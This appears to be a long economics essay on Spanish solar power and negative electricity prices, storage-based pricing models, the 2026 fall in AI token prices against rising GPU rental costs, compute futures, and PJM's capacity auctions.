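
Negative prices have not made Spanish electricity cheap overall. According to Electricity Maps, the number of negative hours nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, yet the average price rose from 63.2 to 66.3 euros. In one week of spring 2026, prices ranged from 156.8 euros on Monday evening to −10 euros on Sunday afternoon, according to DNV's *Power Markets Weekly*.

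*The solar discount* (Dalmau Giménez, 2026) uses published bids to reconstruct every auction from January 2025 to June 2026. From 28 February to 30 June 2026, the price averaged 51.6 euros overall but only 22.1 euros between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., which implies an average of about 81 euros for the other twelve hours.

Dalmau Giménez then reran the auctions without the Spanish solar farms, allowing imports, gas plants and dams to respond, and got an average price of 115.2 euros. The difference between this and the actual average is a good estimate of what solar saved buyers in those four months. It is a less reliable guide to what power would cost if Spain had never built the farms, because investors would have built other plants instead.

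The period began with the outbreak of war with Iran, which nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz to gas tankers. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of power, so a gas price rise of one euro per MWh adds two euros to the cost of each MWh of power. Dalmau Giménez estimates that each extra euro on gas raised the average power price by 1.69 euros, and would have raised it by 2.11 without solar. The margins of error are wide, but a smaller effect with solar makes sense, since the cost of gas matters less in hours when gas plants do not set the power price.

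In early September 2026, Spain set a record for solar output on a September day and, in the same week, had its highest daily electricity price in several years (Jowett, 2026, *European markets set daily solar records for September*). The price averaged 141.03 euros over the first 20 days of the month, up from 59.65 a year earlier. *La electricidad se dispara en el mercado mayorista en un mes caluroso* (Mayo, 2026) attributes the rise to expensive gas, weak wind and hot weather, and lower daytime prices to solar.

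A daily average can combine the two. Suppose solar holds the price at 20 euros for ten hours and gas sets it for the other fourteen. If power from gas costs 90 euros, the day averages 61. If it costs 200 euros, the day averages 125, no matter how many panels are producing at noon. In October, the running average for Spain was 169.53 euros, according to REN, the Portuguese grid operator. The daytime hours that the industry still calls "peak" were nearly 30 euros cheaper than the "off-peak" hours.

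### What solar farms earn

A solar farm earns the price in the hours when it produces, which can be far below the daily average. If a farm sells 6 MWh at 20 euros per MWh around midday and 1 MWh at 90 euros towards evening, it earns 210 euros, or 30 per MWh, on a day when the average price is 61. The industry calls the 30 euros per MWh the farm's captured price. Every new solar farm sells in much the same hours and lowers the captured price for all of them. This effect is called cannibalisation.

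From March to June 2026, the price was 5 euros or less in 59.4 per cent of the periods between 8 am and 8 pm, according to Dalmau Giménez. Many solar farms instead sell their power through long-term contracts, usually for 10 to 15 years, but the price of new contracts has fallen too. Diari Catalunya's *Prices for major solar electricity contracts in Spain drop to lowest level* reports that it averaged 32.50 euros at the end of 2025, down 16.6 per cent, based on data from the energy marketplace LevelTen. Existing contracts protect the farms that signed them, but new farms get much less protection because buyers will not agree to pay far more than they expect to pay on the market.

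*Las grandes eléctricas españolas frenan inversiones en renovables* (Vélez, 2026) reports that Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy have responded by cutting their planned spending on renewables and putting more into grids. Solar owners have asked the state for help, according to *¿Se avecina un 'Banco Malo' para la fotovoltaica?* (Roca, 2026). In pv magazine's *Spain records 397 hours of negatives prices in Q1* (2026), José Donoso, director of the solar association UNEF, calls the pricing system "ill-suited to a scenario of high renewable penetration and low demand". UNEF expects new demand, including data centres, to absorb the surplus within three to five years. Until then it wants a minimum price, bridge loans and an end to a 7 per cent tax on generators' revenue.

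The low price hurts the owners, but it accurately signals the value of one more solar farm. If there is already spare power at noon, another farm that produces only then adds nothing until demand grows or somebody stores the surplus. Other investors can learn from the owners' losses what not to build, which is close to the test that Coase thought a free bridge would lack.

### The argument that such a market must fail

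Gas plants still set the evening price in Spain. Many researchers have argued that a market without them would fail. Taylor and colleagues warned in 2016 that, without fuel costs, the usual pricing method "would simply result in all prices being equal to zero".

Suppose that only wind and solar farms supply power and that customers use 30 GW whatever it costs. If the farms can supply 31 GW, competition drives the price to zero. If they can supply only 29 GW, raising the price doesn't reduce demand, so the grid operator has to cut some customers off. Regulators can set the price during shortages based on what a blackout costs customers. If they choose 2,000 euros, the price is always either zero or 2,000 euros.

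In principle, investors could still recover their fixed costs. A backup plant that costs 100,000 euros a year per megawatt would need 50 hours a year at 2,000 euros per megawatt-hour. But if the country has slightly too much capacity, those hours disappear and the plant earns nothing. Even with the right capacity, bad weather might bring 500 such hours in one year and none in the next nine, and few lenders would wait that long. A government might also cap the price during the one winter when the plant would have recovered its costs.

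### How storage sets a price

Brown, Neumann and Riepin (2024) reply in *Price formation without fuel costs* that these problems come mainly from assuming that customers use the same amount of electricity at any price. They argue that storage can set a sensible price in most hours if customers respond even slightly to prices.

A battery has no fuel cost, but using its charge has an opportunity cost, because its owner could sell the same power later. Suppose a battery returns 85 per cent of the electricity it takes in, and its owner expects a price of 90 euros per MWh at night. One MWh bought at noon becomes 0.85 MWh at night, worth 76.50 euros, so the owner will pay up to about that much for it. Once the battery is full, its owner will refuse 60 euros per MWh at six o'clock if the price at nine is likely to be 90.

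In the earlier example, solar, wind and nuclear plants could supply 50 GW at noon, 20 GW more than customers wanted. If the country's batteries can take in only 12 GW, some power still goes to waste and the price stays at zero. If they can take in 25 GW, their owners compete for the surplus and can bid the price up to about 76 euros.

Battery owners need a margin to pay for the batteries, so the noon price would normally settle lower. Suppose a battery has to make 30 euros on each MWh it sells to cover its fixed cost, and gas keeps the night price at 90 euros per MWh. Investors will then add batteries until the noon price reaches 51 euros, when buying enough power to sell 1 MWh after losses costs 60 euros. Solar farms that earned nothing at noon would now earn 51 euros per MWh. Trading of this kind already provides a growing share of European batteries' income, according to *Los ingresos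 de las baterías en Europa migran de los servicios auxiliares* (Sánchez Molina, 2026).

Batteries suit the gap between noon and night. For windless weeks, Brown and colleagues' model uses hydrogen, which electrolysers make from surplus power and turbines later burn. If hydrogen is worth 100 euros per MWh, an electrolyser that keeps 70 per cent of the energy will pay up to 70 euros for electricity. A turbine that keeps 50 per cent needs at least 200 euros to sell it back. Leaving batteries aside, the main possibilities are:

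| Wind and solar output | What sets the price | Price in euros |
|---|---|---|
| More than customers and electrolysers can use | Wind and solar farms | 0 |
| More than customers want, but electrolysers can take the rest | Electrolysers | 70 |
| Less than customers want, but turbines can fill the gap | Turbines | 200 |
| Too little even with every turbine running | Customers who prefer to use less | Above 200 |

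The last row is essential, because stored hydrogen is valuable only if somebody will later pay for the power. If customers' willingness to pay jumps from nothing to 2,000 euros, storage owners have no values in between to base their bids on. In Brown and colleagues' main version, customers would use 110 units if power were free, 105 at 100 euros, 100 at 200 euros and 95 at 400 euros. At a price of 100 euros, the demand elasticity is about 0.05, so a 10 per cent rise in price cuts consumption by half a per cent. Other researchers had measured a similar response among industrial users in Germany.

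Dams had long shown that a plant without fuel costs can set a price. For decades, their operators have priced water by what they could earn from using it later. *Price Formation in a Highly-Renewable, Sector-Coupled Energy System* (Geis, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that pumped hydro, which stores energy by moving water uphill, set the price in 21 per cent of hours in Germany in 2020.

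### Seventy years of weather

Brown and colleagues tested the idea with hourly weather data from 1951 to 2020 for Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. For each country, they calculated the best mix of wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen equipment, given their costs and what customers would pay. The electricity price in each hour is the shadow price of power in that calculation.

The main results are for Germany, and those for the other two countries were similar. When customers did not respond to prices below 2,000 euros, the price was zero in 89 per cent of hours and above 400 euros in 8.5 per cent, and the high prices were concentrated in the 1960s. When customers responded slightly, the price was zero in 31 per cent of hours and above 400 euros in 3.9 per cent. Zero prices would still be much more common than in Spain, where prices were at or below zero in nearly 10 per cent of hours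 in 2025, according to Strategic Energy.

These first runs were unrealistically favourable because the computer had all the weather data in advance. The researchers therefore chose the equipment using 35 randomly selected years and tested it on the other 35. Operators could see only four days ahead, and hydrogen plants followed a fixed rule based on hydrogen's average value. With responsive customers, every type of equipment recovered at least 97.2 per cent of its costs. The average price rose from 95.4 to 126.2 euros because operators could not see further ahead, but customers lost only 0.8 per cent of their power.

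This is strong evidence against the claim that prices must collapse without fuel costs, but it doesn't show that investors are safe. Equipment recovered only 67 to 82 per cent of its costs when the researchers made all capacities 5 per cent too large, and earned profits of 14 to 190 per cent when they made them 5 per cent too small. Those losses and profits would push investors back towards the right capacity, but a country that adds 10 GW of solar in a year and then waits for demand to catch up can easily overshoot by 5 per cent. Spain's solar slump therefore fits the model reasonably well.

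The model also balances supply and demand partly by having people use less electricity. Consumption falls by a fifth for a day or two roughly every other year, and two such shortages in the 70 years last ten days. The consumers who cut back are those least willing to pay, which may be factories with flexible hours or households short of money. Adding reserve plants would make the shortages less severe, and in the model it barely changes the other results.

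Geis and colleagues use a larger model of Germany that also includes heating, transport and industry. The model adds equipment in five-year steps until the country stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere in 2045. They calculate what each technology would bid in every hour to find which one sets the price. In the 2045 system, the price is above zero in 75 per cent of hours, and storage and hydrogen production often set it.

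This support is only partly independent, since Brown and Neumann worked on both studies. But Geis and colleagues also describe a separate model by Antweiler and Müsgens, in which surplus wind and solar power sets a zero price less than 10 per cent of the time. However, Mallapragada and colleagues found that near-zero prices became much more common in a future American system, even with cheap long-term storage. Brown and colleagues attribute such results to the assumption that demand is fixed, and their own comparison supports this explanation.

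Both models assume perfect competition, so no company is large enough to gain by holding back power. Each treats a country as a single point with no grid bottlenecks. Brown and colleagues also use the same demand curve at every hour and assume perfect four-day forecasts. Geis and colleagues leave out plants that have to keep running, one of the main causes of negative prices today. The most doubtful assumption is probably how customers behave in a severe shortage, because the demand curve has to hold at prices of thousands of euros, with which there is little experience.

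### Contracts, subsidies and fixed tariffs

Brown and colleagues accept that the hourly market may not be enough on its own to make a renewable system cheap. Nearly all of a solar farm's cost comes at the start, so the cost of its power depends heavily on the interest rate. For a farm that costs 1 million euros, repayments over 25 years are about 64,000 euros a year at 4 per cent interest and 94,000 at 8 per cent. A guarantee that persuades lenders to accept the lower rate cuts the cost of the power by nearly a third.

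Spain uses several kinds of guarantee. Solar farms that opened before 2013 sell in the market and receive extra payments from the state. Many later farms have the long-term contracts described above. A contract for difference is another common guarantee in Europe. If the agreed price is 40 euros and the market price is 25, the state pays the farm 15, and if the market price is 60, the farm pays back 20.

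Guarantees can also weaken the price signal. If the contract always makes up the difference, a farm will keep producing when the price is −30 euros, because it still ends up with 40. A contract can avoid this by paying nothing when prices are negative, but the farm then bears the risk again. Some Spanish farms have contracts like this, and pv magazine lists them among the most exposed. UNEF's minimum price would also weaken the signal, in this case for storage. If power is free at noon and sells for 90 euros at night, a battery makes 90 euros on each MWh it sells. A minimum price of 40 euros would cut that to 43, reducing the incentive to store the surplus.

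Many customers don't pay the hourly price. Qué!'s *Precio de la luz en tu factura* (2026) explains that only the regulated hourly tariff and contracts linked to the market pass on negative prices, so a household on a fixed price has no financial reason to run its washing machine at noon. On the regulated tariff, by contrast, electricity on 25 November 2026 cost 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour between two and three in the afternoon and about seven times as much at night, according to ECOticias' *Precio de la luz hoy, miércoles 25 de noviembre, por horas* (2026).

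The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also pays industrial users to be ready to switch off. In a November 2026 auction, it bought 2,068 megawatts of such reductions for the first half of 2027 (El Periódico de la Energía, *Red Eléctrica asigna 2.068 MW al servicio de respuesta de la demanda*, 2026). In early October it had called on all the users then under contract, for the tenth time that year, because renewable output was low and some gas plants were unavailable (Roca, *Red Eléctrica para a la industria por décima vez*, 2026). These users respond to scarcity much as Brown and colleagues' model requires, but under contracts agreed in advance, which other customers pay for through their bills.

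## AI tokens and chip rentals in 2026: output prices fall while input prices rise

As solar power became cheaper at noon in Spain, solar farms earned less. In 2026, by contrast, using AI became much cheaper while renting the chips that run it became more expensive.

AI companies bill most business use by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. No single price covers the whole market, but Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that two price indexes had fallen by about half from their peaks by late October. The index from Silicon Data, a data company, fell 54 per cent, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to about 95 cents. The index from Ramp, which manages spending for businesses, fell 48 per cent, from $1.22 in late February to about 63 cents.

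Silicon Data's index averages the prices of more than 400 models each day. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, says the average is weighted by spending, while Phillips says it is weighted by volume. If customers buy 1 million tokens at $2 per million and 3 million at 40 cents per million, weighting by volume gives an average of 80 cents per million, while weighting by spending gives $1.40. With either method, the index falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price.

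Ramp's index uses what American businesses on its platform pay OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers. It leaves out consumers and anyone who runs a downloaded model. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites a March peak of $1.15 from Ramp's September figures, so the size of the fall depends on the version of the data.

### What it costs to rent a chip

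Most rental indexes follow a few Nvidia chips, chiefly the H100 from 2022 and the newer B200. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that Silicon Data's H100 index fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, as more than 300 providers entered the market. By early 2026 rents had started to rise, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 rentals rose by 40 per cent.

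Several later measures of chip rents also rose. Armani (2026), in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, derived an H100 rent from bets on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives figures from Ornn, a platform for trading compute, and links the rise to a shortage of newer chips. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* gives list prices from the cloud company Nebius.

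| Measure | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Kalshi bets | H100 | $1.70 (March) | $2.75 (August) |
| Ornn index | H100 | $2.69 (early August) | $3.28 (7 September) |
| Nebius list price | H100 | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) |
| Nebius list price | B200 | $7.15 (September) | $8.50 (October) |

These measures cover different parts of a scattered market. Silicon Data gets its data from neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) and its sister firm Compute Exchange, according to Kutler (2026). Ornn publishes settled prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of private contracts. None of them can show what it costs an AI company to use its own chips.

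The indexes can also differ for the same chip. In May, Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to the guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. In mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74, but the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The H100's rental price may therefore have lost much of its September gain. The rise looks firmer for newer chips, since Armani found that B200 rents rose nearly 80 per cent between March and August.

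### Why a chip can cost more when its output costs less

A company that rents a chip to sell tokens will pay no more in rent than the revenue left after running costs. If the chip produces *n* million tokens an hour, each million sells for *p*, and electricity and other running costs come to *e* an hour, the maximum rent is *pn* − *e* an hour. With 2 million tokens an hour at $2 per million and running costs of 50 cents an hour, the maximum rent is $3.50 an hour.

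Now suppose better software lets the same chip produce 6 million tokens an hour, and the price falls to $1. The chip brings in $6 an hour, and the company would pay up to $5.50 for it. Tokens cost half as much, but the chip is worth 57 per cent more.

As with the water pumps in Dupuit's hilltop town, the result depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If the number of chips is fixed, tripling what each one produces triples the number of tokens for sale. In the example, customers buy them all at half the old price, which implies a demand elasticity of about 1.6 (ignoring the minus sign). With an elasticity of exactly 1, the price would have to fall by two-thirds. The chip would then bring in $4 an hour, as it did at the start, and the rent would not change.

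AI companies can also use chips to train new models, which earn nothing until they are ready. If companies will pay $5 an hour for a chip to train on, anyone who wants it for serving customers has to match that price, even if the tokens it produces are worth less than before. The rent then reflects what investors expect future models to earn.

### The Jevons paradox

People who think AI demand will keep up with falling prices often cite the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. Coal was the input, so the paradox holds for AI only if total use of compute rises as each token takes less of it. A rise in token use alone is the normal response to a lower price.

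Suppose that the compute needed for a token halves and that the price of a token halves with it.

| Demand elasticity | Tokens used | Spending on tokens | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as much | 0.71 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as many | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 1.41 times as much | 1.41 times as much |

Only the last row is a Jevons paradox, although token use rises in all three.

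Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that businesses on Ramp's platform used more tokens in August and September 2026 but spent no more on them. If spending had stayed flat throughout the 48 per cent fall in price, use would have risen to 1/0.52, or about 1.9 times its earlier level. The elasticity would then be ln(1.92)/ln(0.52), or minus one, as in the middle row.

This estimate is weak because Ramp's spending was flat for only two months, while the price fell over about eight, and spending had been growing before August. Customers may also use more tokens because models have improved or because they have had time to build products around them, rather than because the price fell. By late November, though, Kharazian was saying that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.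 If the elasticity is near one for these customers, efficiency gains in serving them would not by themselves push up chip rents.

### Testing the explanations

A price war would explain why token prices fell while chip rents rose. If a company halves its price without becoming more efficient, customers with an elasticity of one use twice as many tokens. The company then needs twice as many chips but earns the same revenue, so chip rents rise and its margin shrinks. There is good evidence of price cutting. Roytburg reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent. Between 1 August and early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 38 per cent at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22 per cent at Anthropic, to 90 cents.

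Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a weaker explanation. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven of them with eight closed models and finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, thinks switching to open models partly explains the fall in the company's index. But Ramp's index, which includes only OpenAI and Anthropic, fell nearly as far. Only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models. Open models could still matter indirectly if OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices to keep customers.

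Customers have also moved to cheaper models from the same two companies. The most advanced models' share of use dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. If advanced models cost $2 per million tokens and the others 50 cents, that shift alone would lower the average price by 9 per cent. The shift helps to explain the fall in prices, but it would need to be far larger, or the price gap far wider, to explain most of it.

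Caching might account for much more of the decline. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour sends much of the same text back to the model at every step. The provider can store, or cache, the results of processing that text and charge much less when it is sent again. Suppose fresh tokens cost $2 per million and cached tokens 20 cents. If the cached share rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the average price falls by 55 per cent, from $1.64 to 74 cents, with no change in the price list. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, told Phillips that caching was contributing to the decline, but gave no figure. Cached tokens also take little compute, so the growth in token use overstates the growth in demand for chips.

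Phillips argues that the gap between the two kinds of price leaves AI companies increasingly "underwater", with costs above what they can charge. A price war could lead companies to sell below cost, but the indexes alone can't establish that this is happening. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 2 million tokens in that time, the rent is $1 per million tokens. If the chip later rents for $3 an hour but produces 8 million, the rent falls to about 38 cents per million. A company whose price had dropped from $2 to $1 per million tokens would still cover its rent. Whether companies lose money on each token depends on how much more efficient their models have become, which neither index measures.

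Efficiency gains surely explain part of the fall in token prices. Hou says new generations of models have been more capable and cheaper. SemiAnalysis attributes the early rise in chip rents to Anthropic's rapid growth, wider use of open models and the money that AI companies had raised from investors. That money can pay for training that current customers do not fund. Supply has also been slow to respond. According to Armani, J.P. Morgan expects prices of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to more than quintuple between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. A shortage of chips alone should have made tokens more expensive, so it cannot be the full explanation.

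Price cuts, cheaper models and caching probably lowered the average token price, while growing use, training and slow supply probably pushed up chip rents. The indexes do not show how much each factor contributed.

### Compute that prices do not allocate

Much compute is sold without an hourly market price. A subscriber to an AI service often pays a fixed monthly fee for an allowance of use, which the provider can reset. Ornn points out that the posted price per token applies only to use beyond the allowance, so requests within it cost the subscriber nothing extra. Once the allowance runs out, the subscriber has to pay the posted price or wait. When chips are busy, a free request takes compute from someone else, unlike another song on a streaming service, so the provider needs a limit to ration compute in place of a price.

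Queues and reservations, as well as prices, determine who gets chips. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that buyers had already booked the capacity due to open by August or September, so a newcomer willing to pay the market rent might still have had to wait months. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the neocloud CoreWeave had signed contracts into 2029 even for a type of chip that dates from 2020.

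A company that has reserved a chip still has a reason to consider its current market price if it can sublet the chip. For example, if it reserved an H100 at $1.70 an hour and could sublet it for $2.75, using the chip has an opportunity cost of $2.75 an hour. But if the contract forbids subletting, the company may run a task worth only $1 an hour because the rent is already paid, while another company goes without a chip that would earn it $2.75 an hour.

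Managers at an AI company decide how to divide its chips among research, training and paying customers. They can estimate a shadow price for chips by comparing what another thousand would add to each use. They can see what customers pay, but they have to guess what an experiment will be worth. AI companies publish little about how they make these choices, so outsiders can't tell how well they make them.

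Business customers ration AI among their staff, and some have done it badly. In the spring of 2026, some companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which encouraged waste because an employee could climb the ranking by asking a model to do pointless work. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, according to Roytburg, and companies have since begun to set cheaper models as the default.

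Public research programmes often award compute by application. Under the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation opened in 2024, researchers submit proposals and reviewers decide which ones receive computing time. This lets a poorly funded team compete on the quality of its idea, but the reviewers have no price to help them judge what the same chips could achieve elsewhere. Some proposals would go much further and give everyone a share of compute. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan aims to widen access for academics and startups by improving the financial market for compute. A better market could make a university's costs more predictable, but would not give it more money to bid with.

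### Trading in compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something in the future. Suppose a startup will need 100 H100s for a 30-day month and buys 100 contracts at $2.75 an hour. If the average rent that month is $3.25, the startup pays an extra $36,000 for the chips and receives the same amount from the contracts. A neocloud can sell the same contracts to protect itself against a fall in rents.

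CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced in August that it would launch H100 and B200 contracts of this kind on 5 October, if regulators agreed. Each would cover a month's rent for one chip and use Silicon Data's indexes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, instead asked for public comment. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which private deals set most prices, and raises the possibility that dominant companies could manipulate those prices.

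CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected that Kalshi was already offering a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not get approval in time for its planned launch. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November, according to Srinivasan (2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

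Little trading has taken place so far. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*, reports $4.4 million of contracts on chip rents at Kalshi up to 27 July and $285,000 at its rival Polymarket. By comparison, more than $70 billion of oil futures trade every day. In early August, a Kalshi contract that would pay $1 if the average rent of Nvidia's H200 chip exceeded $5 that month cost 30 cents, implying a chance of about 30 per cent. The research firm Allium found that the rental price such contracts implied two days before they closed was typically still about 10 per cent away from the final one.

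Larger exchanges would probably attract more traders, as Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts, but the traders would still have to agree on what they were trading. The 79-cent gap between October's two H100 measures is larger than the 50-cent rise that the startup in the example wanted to insure against. If the startup's own supplier raised prices while the index stayed flat, the contracts would pay nothing.

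### Which signals misled investors

Chip rents have allocated existing chips fairly well, giving owners a reason to keep old chips running and buyers a reason to move small jobs to cheaper models. Rising rents for four-year-old H100s also suggest that large technology companies were reasonable to spread the cost of their chips over long lives, at least while newer chips are scarce. The investor Michael Burry had argued in 2025 that these lives were too long. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if it lasts six years, but $10,000 a year if it is worthless after three, in which case profits are lower than they look. Ornn also defends the longer lives, but it has a commercial interest in doing so because it is developing products that protect chip owners against a fall in resale values, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*.

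Rents were much less useful as a forecast. They fell in 2025, and SemiAnalysis notes that observers had expected them to keep falling. Anyone who put off reserving chips for that reason faced higher rents and full order books in 2026.

People misread token prices and token counts in opposite directions. A fall in the average price can look like weak demand even when caching explains part of it, and a surge in tokens can look like rising revenue even when customers are spending no more. Customer spending is the better guide to what AI companies earn. Ramp's figures gave investors an early reason for caution, but they cover only one group of American businesses.

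Investors in new data centres need to know what compute will rent for in several years, but almost no one is trading on those future prices. The largest American cloud companies are on track to invest $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $1.1 trillion in 2027. By mid-August, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had put $230 million into contracts on companies' market value and only $124,000 into contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue, according to Armani. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of neocloud bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

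High rental prices show that more chips would be useful now, but if companies all respond by building more, they can create a glut, as Spain's solar developers did. How far rental prices would fall depends partly on whether compute keeps a scarcity rent once chips are easier to make. Armani compares the risk to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when the price of network capacity collapsed and bankrupted companies that had borrowed to build it.

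## Electricity and land for data centres: the PJM auction and connection queues

Every rented AI chip needs electricity and space in a building with a strong grid connection. The supply of both responds slowly to demand, because a power plant or high-voltage line can take five years or more to plan and build. The effects are easiest to see in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. This area includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

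### Paying power plants to be available

PJM has an hourly electricity market, as Spain does, but it also pays plants to be ready to run. A plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days may not sell enough electricity to cover its fixed costs. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that the extra payment is meant to keep existing plants open and attract new ones when the region needs them.

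PJM sets the payment in an auction, normally held three years before the capacity is needed. It forecasts the highest demand of that year, adds a reserve, and tries to buy that much capacity. As in Spain's auction, the last offer needed sets the price for every plant, in this case in dollars per megawatt per day. Utilities and other suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

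Suppose plants offer 60 MW at $20, 35 MW at $50 and 10 MW at $150, and nobody can build another plant in time.

| Capacity needed | Capacity bought | Price per MW-day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 90 MW | $50 | $4,500 |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | $150 | $15,000 |
| 110 MW, with prices capped at $325 | 105 MW | $325 | $34,125 |
| 110 MW, with prices capped at $550 | 105 MW | $550 | $57,750 |

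If a new data centre raises the capacity needed from 90 to 100 MW, the total cost rises by $10,500 a day. The data centre pays $1,500 for its own 10 MW, and everyone else pays the remaining $9,000. Once the need exceeds 105 MW, a higher price does not bring in any more capacity. PJM's real auction is less abrupt because it uses a demand curve, so the price it will pay rises gradually as capacity falls short.

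### From $29 to $325

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve is the capacity left over at the forecast peak.

| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve wanted | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $10.9 billion | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7% | 20.4% |
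| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0% | 14.7% |

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the last four auctions' $63.6 billion cost to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). If each auction had cost $2.2 billion, as the one for 2024/25 did, the four would have cost $8.8 billion. Data centres would then account for a little over half of the $54.8 billion increase, though this comparison is rough because 2024/25 was unusually cheap.

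Many of these data centres do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that, of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centres not yet built.

The closure of old plants also raised prices, as did a change in how PJM estimates each plant's reliability. From 2025/26, the new method reduced the capacity that many plants could offer. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM's auction design and modelling for most of the rise in bills, and estimate that modelling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing model of the grid, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

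### The price cap

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint in December 2024 asking the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, to lower the auction's maximum price. PJM settled by agreeing to a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions. Without the deal, the next auction would have had a cap of about $500 and no floor, according to Utility Dive. FERC approved the deal over the objections of the market monitor and some power companies. The White House and all 13 governors in the region then backed an extension, according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026). FERC accepted the extension in April 2026.

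PJM reran the auction for 2028/29 without the cap or the floor. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the cost rose by $13.3 billion, but the auction bought only 77 MW more, about a tenth of a large power plant. Nearly all the extra money would have been scarcity rent, because it would have gone to plants that had already offered to run for $325 or less.

That is good evidence that the cap barely reduced capacity in this one auction. It is much weaker evidence about later years, because the simulation reused the offers companies had made under the cap and could not include plants they might have planned without it.

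The cap also removed information from prices. Between 2026/27 and 2028/29, a small surplus turned into a shortage of more than 6,800 MW, while the actual price fell slightly. In PJM's simulations without a cap, the price rose from $388.57 to $529.80 and then to $554.72. With the cap, every area had the same price, but the latest simulation put the price around Chicago at $776.69, which would have helped investors see where a new plant was worth most.

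### What a high price can and cannot do

A high price can keep an old plant from closing, lead owners to repair plants, or fund payments to customers who use less at the peak. Yet the response has been small even at prices more than ten times those of 2024/25. The latest auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and expansions of existing ones, and capacity from customers willing to cut their use fell slightly.

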